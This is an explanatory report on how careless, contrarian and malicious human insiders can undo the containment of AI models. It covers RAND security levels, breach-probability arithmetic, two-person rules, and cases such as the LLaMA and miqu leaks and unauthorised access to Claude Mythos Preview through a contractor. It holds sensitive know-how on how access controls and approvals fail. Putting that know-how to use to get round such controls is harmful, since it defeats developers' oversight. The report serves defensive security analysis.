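# Careless and contrarian insiders as a weak point in AI model containment

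## Insiders, containment and personnel security: the basic ideas

Containment means keeping an AI model's weights (the files that make it up), actions and release within the limits its developer has set. Leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, contain their strongest models by keeping the weights inside the company, restricting what the models can reach while staff are testing them, and requiring approval before anyone changes or releases them.

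Those limits depend on insiders, the people with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge, including contractors and partners' staff as well as employees. Insiders build and operate the controls around a model, and they can undo them by mistake, out of curiosity or because they believe a control is wrong. Personnel security deals with this risk through measures such as vetting (checking a person's background and reliability before granting access), limits on access, supervision, monitoring, reporting channels and exit procedures.

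It is less clear how much of the danger comes from insiders rather than outside hackers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND sorted 38 ways to steal a model into nine categories. Only one category concerns recruiting, pressuring or planting people, although insiders play a part in many of the others. The 32 experts RAND interviewed, two of whom specialised in insider threats, generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

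### Model weights

A large AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and alter it.

Weights are far more expensive to produce than to use. RAND cited estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

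Someone who takes the weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. Customers' requests normally go to computers that the developer controls, where it can watch for misuse, refuse requests or close accounts. It can do none of this for a copy on a machine it doesn't control. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, added that more training can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

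The developer also cannot recall the copy. A company can change a stolen password or withdraw a faulty product that runs on its own servers, but it cannot delete a file from computers it does not control. Each person who holds the file can make more copies. A court order might remove some of them, but nobody could show that none remained. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that ranked among the best then in existence.

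Model weights can fill terabytes of storage, which helps the defender because a security team can watch for large transfers or physically restrict them. Knowledge is harder to contain. RAND observed that an engineer could memorise a model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and leave the building with it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, made a similar point about algorithmic secrets, which may amount to a couple of lines of code.

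### What containment covers

Custody of the weights, the most familiar part of containment, means that the developer decides where copies may exist and who may read them. An employee can defeat these restrictions by copying the weights to a more convenient but less well protected machine, perhaps only to get an experiment running sooner.

Limits on reach apply to a model still in the company's possession. Staff may test it on a computer with no route to the internet, or allow it to use only some tools. An engineer who connects that computer to an outside network to fix a fault has removed the limit, even if no file has left the building. Isolation fails fairly often, even in organisations that take great care over it. One expert told RAND that automated tests on secret and top-secret government networks found unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year. This is one person's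 account, and it does not separate human error from technical faults.

The people who approve changes and releases decide which version of a model runs, which safeguards it has, and who may use it. Many companies apply a two-person rule here, which requires two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action. A reviewer can defeat the rule by approving a colleague's change without reading it.

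Some containment failures are more serious than others. A company can cut a network connection or reverse a bad change, though perhaps too late to prevent harm. Once someone else has the weights, they decide what the model may reach and who may use it, so the company loses those two forms of control as well as custody.

### Careless, contrarian and malicious insiders

A careless insider causes a security failure without intending harm, by making a mistake, rushing or taking a shortcut. A contrarian insider knowingly breaks a control out of curiosity or because they think it is wrong or pointless. A malicious insider steals, sabotages or spies for gain, for revenge or for an outside party.

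Official schemes classify insiders differently. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), separates unintentional threats from intentional ones. It describes intentional threats as acts for personal benefit or out of a personal grievance, which leaves no clear place for someone who breaks a rule on principle. Oddly, its unintentional group includes negligent people who know the rules and choose to ignore them. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used to define an insider as someone who exploits legitimate access, or intends to, "for unauthorised purposes". That definition covers contrarians but not employees who make honest mistakes. NPSA has since announced a change to it.

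Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They compare insiders on five points: how deliberate the act is, how far an outsider directs it, how well the person conceals it, whether the inclination arose before or after joining, and how much access the person has. Some recent work, including theirs and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), also calls AI models "insiders", but here the word refers only to people.

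Three awkward cases show what the definitions can and cannot settle.

An engineer who knowingly skips a security review to meet a deadline is careless rather than contrarian if the motive is haste. This engineer doesn't object to the review and would have waited for it in a quieter week. CISA would call this negligence, and *Reducing Insider Risk*, from NPSA's predecessor CPNI, closely describes it as "deliberate non-compliance (due to pressure of work)". An engineer who skips the same review because they think reviews are a waste of time is contrarian. The computer logs would look identical in both cases, but a faster review process would help the first engineer and might make no difference to the second.

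A contractor with an account on a company's test system tries out an unreleased model to see what it can do. If the contract permits this, nothing has gone wrong. If the contractor knows it is forbidden, the act is contrarian, even if the only motive is curiosity. It also fits NPSA's old definition, because the contractor used legitimate access for an unauthorised purpose. CISA's scheme fits less well, because the contractor is not seeking gain or acting on a grievance, so the nearest category is negligence. A contractor who never learned of the rule is careless at most, and whoever granted the access without explaining its limits is partly at fault. A contractor who took payment from a competitor to describe the model would be malicious.

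A researcher might give safety findings to an outside evaluator. If the company has an agreement with the evaluator that covers the findings, the researcher has broken no control. If the researcher lacks permission and acts out of conviction, the act is contrarian, whether or not breaking the rule was right. It may also be whistleblowing, which means disclosing suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, often with legal protection. Under Martin and Mercer's definition, the researcher is an insider only if the disclosure betrays trust, and reasonable people will disagree about whether it does.

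Sharing findings about a model is also different from releasing the model. It may breach confidentiality, but it doesn't move the weights or give the model access to anything new. Containment holds unless the findings help someone reach the weights or bypass a control.

Nevo described how organisations that recruit insiders make up a story to suit what an employee already believes, such as that AI should be free for everyone to use, that companies should be more open, or that progress should slow down. If the evaluator in the researcher's case were a front for a foreign intelligence service, the researcher's motive would be the same, but the likely harm would be far greater. Motive alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an insider is, and Martin and Mercer's point about outside direction is a useful second test.

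### Personnel security from hiring to exit

Before hiring someone, employers can check their identity, qualifications, work history and criminal record. ProtectUK, a British guidance service for employers, calls identity verification the most fundamental of these checks and recommends a risk assessment to decide how much screening each role needs.

When a person starts work, the employer explains the rules, has them sign an access agreement and opens the accounts they need. The guiding principle at this stage is least privilege, or giving each person only the access their current task requires. This principle is easier to apply on the first day than later. Martin and Mercer describe how employees collect access as they move between roles, because nobody cancels their old permissions.

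Most personnel security work comes after hiring because, as NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security guidance* explains, people's circumstances and attitudes change, gradually or in response to events. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders became active after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Pre-employment screening would miss many of these people because there was nothing yet to find. Employers therefore supervise staff, monitor systems and repeat background checks. Continuous vetting adds automated, repeated checks on people who already have access.

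RAND cited a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. This is a reason to give colleagues a good channel for reporting concerns, but we can learn little from it about how many innocent employees behave in the same way. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) warned that no single indicator is ever likely to identify an insider reliably. Even a cluster of warning signs may have an innocent explanation.

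Departure is a separate stage of personnel security. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* lists hostile departures among the additions. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the recommended steps include removing physical and remote access, recovering equipment and preventing former staff from entering the premises without an escort. CISA's definition of an insider includes people who *had* access because they keep what they know after they leave.

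Martin, who used to run the British authority, and Mercer write that personnel security relies heavily on custom and that much of it has little empirical support.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 study also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for rating a company's defences. Each level describes how capable an attacker a system can probably withstand. RAND suggested a set of measures for each level, and each set includes everything from the levels below.

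| Level | What the system can probably withstand | Measures aimed at staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Basic security training for new employees; least privilege |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Regular training; practice phishing attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Background checks for all; frequent screening, two-person approval and caps on access for sensitive work |
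| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A reliability programme for people with direct access to weights; occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone |

RAND's scale first covers insiders at SL3. RAND left them out of the threats that SL2 should withstand, though it noted that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company can therefore fully meet the SL2 benchmark and still be vulnerable to its own staff.

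At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and anyone with access to weights or other sensitive systems goes through extensive screening every six months. At SL5, even approved staff should be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room, a standard that RAND judged impossible to reach in 2024.

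The scale has two limits as a measure of insider risk. First, RAND studied only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so a high level gives less assurance about what a model can reach during a test or who approves its release. Second, at SL3 RAND mainly had hostile insiders in mind, such as disgruntled employees. It acknowledged that a large portion of insider risk comes from people who mean no harm, but it covered mistakes such as a badly configured system or an exposed password elsewhere, as openings for outside attackers. Many of the measures still help against careless staff. For example, a system that requires a second approval for a change can stop a hurried engineer as well as a thief.

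RAND intended the levels as a rough guide, not a compliance standard, and no public register shows where each company stands. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants companies to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029.

The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is broader than RAND's study and includes protection against tampering. It sorts jobs into five tiers of sensitivity. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and candidates for the two highest tiers and their referees are also interviewed. Staff are rescreened every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest, with continuous monitoring between screenings.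 RAND had proposed rescreening every six months for a security level two steps lower, which suggests that nobody yet has firm evidence on the right interval. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without the government's help.

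## How the number of people with access changes the risk

Each extra person with access raises the chance that someone will undo a model's containment. If we know how likely one insider is to break a control, we can calculate the risk for a group.

### The chance that at least one person acts

Suppose each insider has a probability p of breaking a particular control in any given year. The chance that one insider leaves it alone is 1 − p. If people behave independently, the chance that two insiders both leave it alone is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that N insiders all do so is (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one person breaks the control, so the yearly risk is:

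1 − (1 − p)^N

If each insider had, for illustration, a 0.1% chance of causing a breach in a given year, the yearly risk of at least one breach would be about 63% with 1,000 insiders and 5% with 50. With 1,000 insiders, we would expect an average of one breach a year, but the risk is below 100% because some years would have two or three breaches and others none.

| Each person's yearly chance (p) | 50 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
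|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Halving the number of people with access roughly halves the risk of a breach when that risk is small, but does much less when it is large. If each insider had a 1% chance of causing a breach each year, a company that went from 1,000 insiders to 500 would still face a 99% annual risk. Risk also builds up over time, so 50 insiders who each have a 0.1% chance per year have a 22% chance of causing at least one breach in five years.

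The US National Security Agency (NSA) planned a much larger cut after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets in 2013. The Fiscal Times reported that the agency's director wanted to cut about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators, largely by automating their work. If p is 0.1%, a cut of that size would lower the yearly risk from 63% to 9.5%. RAND likewise advises AI companies to reduce how many people are authorised to access model weights.

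The number of people with access depends on what the company is protecting. Someone who cannot open the weights may still know how the company trained the model, so a list of accounts with access to the weights would miss many of the people who have this knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends limiting how many people have all of it.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula is exact only if people act independently, everyone has the same p, and a single act is enough to cause the failure.

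Staff are unlikely to cause breaches independently of one another, because they share managers, deadlines and grievances. Suppose each person's chance of causing a breach is zero in nine years out of ten, but a bitter dispute raises it to 1% for everyone in the tenth. The average is still 0.1% a year. With 1,000 people, however, the chance of at least one breach in a randomly chosen year is about 10%, compared with 63% if each person had an independent 0.1% chance every year. All the breaches fall in the bad year, when the company should expect about ten. Such a company could go years without a breach and wrongly conclude that its staff were reliable.

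Differences between people hardly change the total risk, but they matter a lot when a company decides whose access to remove. Suppose ten of the 1,000 insiders have a p of 5% and the rest have about 0.05%, which again averages 0.1%. The group's yearly risk is 64%, almost the same as before. If the company cuts the list to 50 but keeps those ten, the risk is 41%, compared with 5% if all 50 had a p of 0.1%. Screening might identify some of the high-risk insiders, but it would also raise false alarms about other people.

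p can also change as the group grows. Bunn (2004) warned that pressure to hire quickly can lead to weaker background checks and shorter training, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to political scientist Scott Sagan's work on nuclear guards. He cited some evidence of this at US nuclear power plants after September 11, 2001. A company that doubles its staff in a hurry may therefore more than double its expected number of breaches.

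One act is enough to defeat some controls but not others. One person with a copy of the weights can cause an irreversible leak, but an engineer who wrongly connects a test computer to the internet may do no harm if a colleague notices in time. If later checks catch nine in ten such mistakes, the effective yearly p per person falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the yearly risk for 1,000 people falls to 9.5%.

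### The unilateralist's curse

A contrarian insider's p depends partly on how good the forbidden act looks to them. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) found that groups whose members all want what is best for everyone act too often when any member can act alone. They named this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose several researchers each have a copy of a model's weights, and publishing them would do more harm than good. Each researcher estimates the net benefit separately. Some estimates are too high and others too low, with no overall bias. Anyone whose estimate is positive publishes, regardless of the others' restraint, so the highest estimate decides the outcome. As the group grows, the average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest tends to move further above it. Auctions have the same problem,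 known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

In the mathematical version, each person estimates the value of acting as V + d, where V is the true value and d is a random error. When V is negative, p is the chance that d is large enough to make the estimate positive, and the chance that at least one of N people acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that the errors follow a bell curve. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit. The chance that someone acts is then about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

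A large enough group may include someone who supports even a terrible idea. If an act's harm is three times the typical error in people's estimates of it, only about one person in 740 would think the act beneficial, yet among 1,000 people there is a 74% chance that at least one would. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, because it concerns the rarest misjudgements.

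Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position first share their evidence and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, but it takes time, and some information is too dangerous to share. People can also allow for the curse privately, by asking why nobody else has acted and requiring a stronger case before going ahead. Or they can keep their own opinion but leave the decision to an existing institution or a majority vote. If five people judge an action whose harm is as large as the typical error in their estimates, the chance that at least one acts alone is 58%, while the chance that a majority wrongly votes in favour is 3%.

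*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works out what perfectly rational people would do without talking to each other. One person's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably had doubts, which is a reason to hold back. But if everyone holds back for this reason, nobody can infer doubts from the others' inaction. Their best strategy is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. For 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, with good and bad outcomes equally likely at the start, that means acting on about 15% of favourable impressions. If the action is harmful, there is then a 43% chance that someone takes it, compared with 99% if they all follow their first impressions and 2% if they vote.

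One objection is that deferring to the group can suppress a dissenter who is right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, classified documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that we may remember successful dissenters better than harmful ones, but they concede that it is not at all clear whether more deference would have made history turn out better. *The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, makes the stronger claim that loyalty and fear of punishment already hold dissenters back too much. It adds that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor in areas such as weapons technology, where the dangers are widely understood.

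Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often limit the damage. A researcher who advances a doubtful drug candidate does little harm, because many later stages of testing exist to find side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups.

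On this view, it matters whether anyone can still step in after a contrarian insider acts. Nobody can recall published weights, so the unilateralist's curse is a strong argument against releasing them on one's own judgement. It is a much weaker argument against taking safety findings to a regulator, who can check them and decide to do nothing.

### The arithmetic of the two-person rule

A two-person rule removes the power to act alone. Suppose 1,000 insiders each still have a 0.1% chance of trying to break the control in a given year, but every attempt now needs a second person's approval. If a is the chance that the second person goes along with it, the yearly risk is:

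1 − (1 − p × a)^N

If the second person has a 0.1% chance of going along, the same as the first person's chance of acting, the yearly risk falls from 63% to about 0.1%. If approvers approve 20% of requests without scrutiny, the risk is about 18%.

The low figure is plausible when the approver would have to join in knowingly, but far too optimistic when the request looks routine and the approver is busy. A company could learn which figure is closer to its own only by measuring, for example through trials of double-checking.

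If approvers let through 5% of bad requests, 1,000 people under a two-person rule pose the same 5% risk as 50 people without one. Doing both, cutting access to 50 people and requiring a second person's approval, lowers the risk to about 1%, even if approvers let through 20% of bad requests.

These results assume that the two people decide independently, which isn't always true. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which about 10% of the crimes were conspiracies among insiders. If one in ten attempts at an AI company involved a willing partner, the yearly risk for 1,000 people would be at least 9.5%, however careful the other approvers were. Coercion can also defeat the two-person rule. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault would open only if two managers worked together. The thieves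 took both managers' families hostage and escaped with £26 million.

Approval rules can also block good decisions. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can stop an action. If five people must all approve an urgent security fix, and each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one of them will block it 58% of the time.

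Two-person control can also be difficult to staff. Schneier on Security's *Protecting Against Leakers* warns that it can double personnel costs. Bunn notes that a small group may not have enough people to apply the rule at all, so a company that gives very few people access may struggle to keep a second approver on duty.

### Sagan's redundancy problem

Adding more approvers may not reduce the risk. Sagan (2004) made a similar argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* about US nuclear sites, where officials had responded to the 2001 attacks by adding guards. He argued that this could make a site less secure. An extra guard might be working for the attackers, which could defeat the whole force. Guards might also relax because they expect a colleague to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

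Shirking is the most relevant of these to approvals. Suppose a single approver misses 20% of bad requests. Two equally careful approvers would both miss only 4%. But if each relies on the other and starts missing half, 25% will get past both, which is worse than having one approver.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that something like this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. This is a guess about one case, and we do not know whether a smaller team would have found the fault.

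Bunn showed that the total effectiveness of a guard force depends heavily on how much each added guard reduces the effectiveness of the others. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Together, two guards are 84% effective, four are 76% effective, and six are completely ineffective. When Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the total rose to about 92% and then declined slowly. He noted that no public data showed which assumption was closer to reality.

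*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes a computer simulation of Sagan's ideas. In it, infiltrators could make a larger force less secure, and shirking made this worse. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but it includes no measurements of real guards. Even with Sagan's own pessimistic numbers, two guards do better than one, so his argument is a better reason to doubt the value of a fourth or fifth approver than to abandon the two-person rule.

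### The unknown value of p

We can't derive the true value of p from these models. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is one of the few attempts to estimate something similar. It uses three exposed secrets: the NSA's internet surveillance, the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which US officials left men with syphilis untreated. From the number of people involved and the time before exposure, Grimes estimated that each person's chance of revealing the secret was between about 4 and 250 in a million a year. For 1,000 people, this would mean a 0.4% to 22% chance each year that at least one of them reveals it.

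Grimes regarded his estimates as lower bounds because he deliberately used high figures for the number of people involved. For the NSA he counted all 30,000 staff, though far fewer would have known about the programme. However, he looked only at secrets that came out, which pushes the estimates up. All three cases also involved alleged wrongdoing, which gave people a reason to speak. They may not have that reason when the secret is a file of model weights.

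At an AI company, p varies from one control to another. An engineer may be quite likely to misconfigure a test computer during a busy year but extremely unlikely to steal the weights. Each control therefore needs its own estimate, which will change with workload, morale and how easy the control is to use.

If 1,000 insiders go a full year without a breach, p, the chance that a given insider causes a breach in a year, could still be as high as 0.3%, because a group with that p would have a year without a breach about 5% of the time. A team of 50 would need 20 years without a breach to provide the same evidence, and even then some breaches might have gone unnoticed.

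## Cases of leaked models and unapproved changes or releases

Nobody knows the chance that a given insider will break a control, but in several publicly known cases, AI models have already spread beyond the limits their developers set. In the best-documented cases, the developer had given legitimate access to people outside its staff, such as researchers, customers, a partner company or a contractor, and had little control over how they worked.

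The cases here are leaks, accidental exposures and one disputed release, all between 2022 and 2026. They do not include sabotage, trade secret theft or unapproved changes to models already in service.

### Recipients who passed a model on

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights approved applicants could download and run on their own machines. Meta said it would grant access case by case to academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society, and its licence ruled out commercial use. On March 3, about a week after Meta began receiving requests, someone posted the model on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked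 to the public.

Meta did not deny the LLaMA leak, and it asked websites to remove copies. The code-sharing site GitHub forwarded one request, and the page went offline. By then, 4chan members were already claiming to run the model on their own computers.

The early reports do not identify who posted the files or why. Futurism's *Loose Lips* inferred that it was most likely someone with early access. That is the simplest explanation, but Meta also told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", so an outsider may have obtained the files by deceiving Meta. In that case, the weak point was the vetting of applicants, and no genuine researcher broke a promise.

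Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, put most of the blame on Meta. In a letter to its chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023), they called the leak regrettable but predictable and the protections "seemingly minimal". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop them from passing the model on. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own computers.

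That alternative would have kept the weights inside the company but limited the research somewhat. The senators acknowledged that some kinds of testing are harder without access to the full model. They also doubted how much Meta wanted to contain LLaMA, since its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. If they were right, we can learn little from the leak about how well a determined company could protect a model that it shares.

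Three months later, the senators could point to only modest harm. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. A Stanford team had built a chatbot from it, then withdrew the chatbot because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The team may not have needed the leak, because university researchers could apply for access. The senators worried more about fraud. They reported that LLaMA, unlike OpenAI's ChatGPT, would write a message pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money.

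The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. A user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried the model noticed that it performed unusually well and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it for publicity.

Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported in *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The files were a compressed copy of an old model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy. The watermark may explain how Mistral found the source so quickly, though Mensch did not say so in his statement.

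Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model. Mensch only suggested, apparently as a joke, that the uploader "might consider attribution". The leak still gave away a valuable model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu matched or beat Mistral's best openly released model in most early tests. Another user soon published a version with the compression reversed, so a company that wanted the files back would have had to pursue altered copies too.

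If Mensch's account is right, the employee was probably a contrarian insider, since a person who uploads a customer's private copy under a pseudonym is unlikely to think the customer allows it. But the account comes only from Mistral, and the employee's version is not public.

Meta and Mistral both relied on recipients to keep a promise after giving them files they could copy freely. A watermark or a licence can help a company find or punish whoever breaks it, but neither prevents the files from being copied in the first place.

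### A release that one partner called a leak

It is less clear whether anyone broke a rule in the case of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-generating model. Researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich developed Stable Diffusion, and a third partner, Stability AI, paid for much of the computing power. The partners released version 1.4 in August 2022. In October, Runway released version 1.5 by itself, "with some controversy", according to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*.

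Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the new version down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face employee julien-c opened a public discussion, *Legal issue(s)*, saying that the site had flagged the dispute and inviting both companies to explain themselves there. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion.

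One commenter pointed out that Runway's version 1.5 was built by further training earlier models, whose licence allowed people to modify and redistribute them. Another suspected that Stability AI had been holding the model back to make it harder to produce sexual images of real people. When other users pointed to an article on the dispute, this commenter took it as confirmation that the restriction was Stability AI's official position, and criticised it. If the suspicion is correct, Runway's release overrode a partner's safety decision, though the licence favoured Runway.

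No individual employee seems to have defied an employer. The partners had apparently never settled who could approve a release, and the one most eager to publish did so. This is the situation Bostrom and colleagues described in their work on the unilateralist's curse, except that it is unclear whether the release was a mistake. A two-person rule inside Runway would have made no difference if both people agreed with the company's position.

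### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took much more care over Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from general release. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

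A small group in a private Discord channel gained access on the same day. The channel was for gathering information about unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's access with information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

The group used Mythos regularly for two weeks before Bloomberg revealed the breach on April 21. Members had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence of any effect beyond them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group still had access when Bloomberg published. Nearly all public knowledge of the case comes from Bloomberg's report, so later articles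 that repeat its details do not confirm them.

The group said its motive was curiosity, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group gave Mythos harmless tasks and did not use it for cyberattacks, which is consistent with that motive. On this account, the contractor's worker was a contrarian insider if they knew the access was forbidden. The other members were outsiders who relied on an insider.

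As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic kept the weights throughout. The group sent requests to a model on computers it did not control, so Anthropic or its supplier could cut off access, which Meta could not do after the LLaMA leak. The delay mattered more than the loss of any file, because a group that wanted to attack someone would have had two weeks with a tool that could find and exploit unknown flaws. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) noted in its headline that the group got the model before the US government's cybersecurity agency.

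At the time of the breach, Anthropic was suing the US Department of Defense for labeling the company a supply-chain risk, and The Next Web argued that the breach weakened Anthropic's claim to control its models rigorously.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies had access. Arithmetic partly supports him. If 3,000 people each had a 0.1% chance of causing a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 95% over the year but only about 0.8% on the first day.

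The group's speed suggests that the main problem was not how widely access was shared. The group was already looking for unreleased models, and one of its members happened to have a job that provided access to one. That person reportedly worked for an evaluator, not a Glasswing partner, so Anthropic could have halved the list of partners and still had the same breach. It would have done better to limit what the contractor's staff could reach and to watch for use that did not match their work.

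Lindner went further and said that if a random online group could get in, China already had. That is possible, but he offered no evidence.

### Accidental exposures at Anthropic

Fortune revealed Anthropic's Mythos model before the company announced it, after finding details in a database that a security lapse had left open to anyone. Anthropic also accidentally exposed source code in 2026. Both were careless failures, as far as the public record shows, and neither released any weights.

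Minor exposures can still help someone later. The Discord group drew on leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, which had probably looked unimportant by itself. An anonymous uploader later used a codename from the leaked source code to make a claim of stolen weights more believable. To judge how serious a careless disclosure is, a company therefore has to consider what someone could combine it with.

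### Motives and missing controls

| Case | Who acted | Motive | Missing or weak control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | Runway, a partner in the project | To publish the latest version | Agreement on who could approve a release |
| LLaMA (2023) | Unknown, probably an approved recipient | Unknown | Barriers to copying; perhaps vetting |
| miqu (2024) | A customer's employee, according to Mistral | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Barriers to copying |
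| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | A contractor's worker and an online group | Curiosity, according to the group | Least privilege for the contractor; monitoring of use |
| Anthropic's documents and source code (2026) | Unknown, apparently staff | None, apparently an accident | A check on what was publicly accessible |

Nobody in the table is known to have acted for money or for a foreign government. Background checks look mainly for debts, criminal records and foreign ties, so they might not have flagged the customer's employee or the contractor's worker. Limits on what recipients could copy or reach would have worked whatever their motives.

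Outsiders revealed most of these cases. Forum users spotted LLaMA and miqu, and journalists reported the exposed documents and the use of Mythos. This suggests weaknesses in the companies' own monitoring, though the public may never hear of problems that monitoring catches early.

### Leaks, theft and the Numbat upload

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025, although LLaMA and miqu had leaked by then.

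This is because they treat theft and leakage as separate ways for weights to get out. Meta and Mistral had willingly sent the files to other people, and someone passed them on. Runway already had the Stable Diffusion weights and claimed the right to publish them. In each case the weights became public without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. The distinction is less clear for LLaMA, because a person who lied to get the files would have done something close to theft.

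The difference between a leaked model and a stolen one matters less for containment than for choosing defences. A developer cannot recall the file in either case, but a stronger barrier around its own network does not protect copies it has sent elsewhere.

The finding also covers only confirmed, public cases, so it does not rule out other thefts. Bengio and colleagues noted that intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including through Microsoft's email systems, and cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore poor evidence that the weights are well protected.

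No theft appears to have been publicly confirmed since, although someone has claimed one. By November 1, 2026, an anonymous user, burner22, had posted what they described as an unfinished Anthropic model on Hugging Face. In *numbat*, burner22 claimed that the model came from the training run for the successor to Mythos, had about 14 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and filled 7.7 terabytes across 772 files. The uploader declined to say more when asked how they had obtained it.

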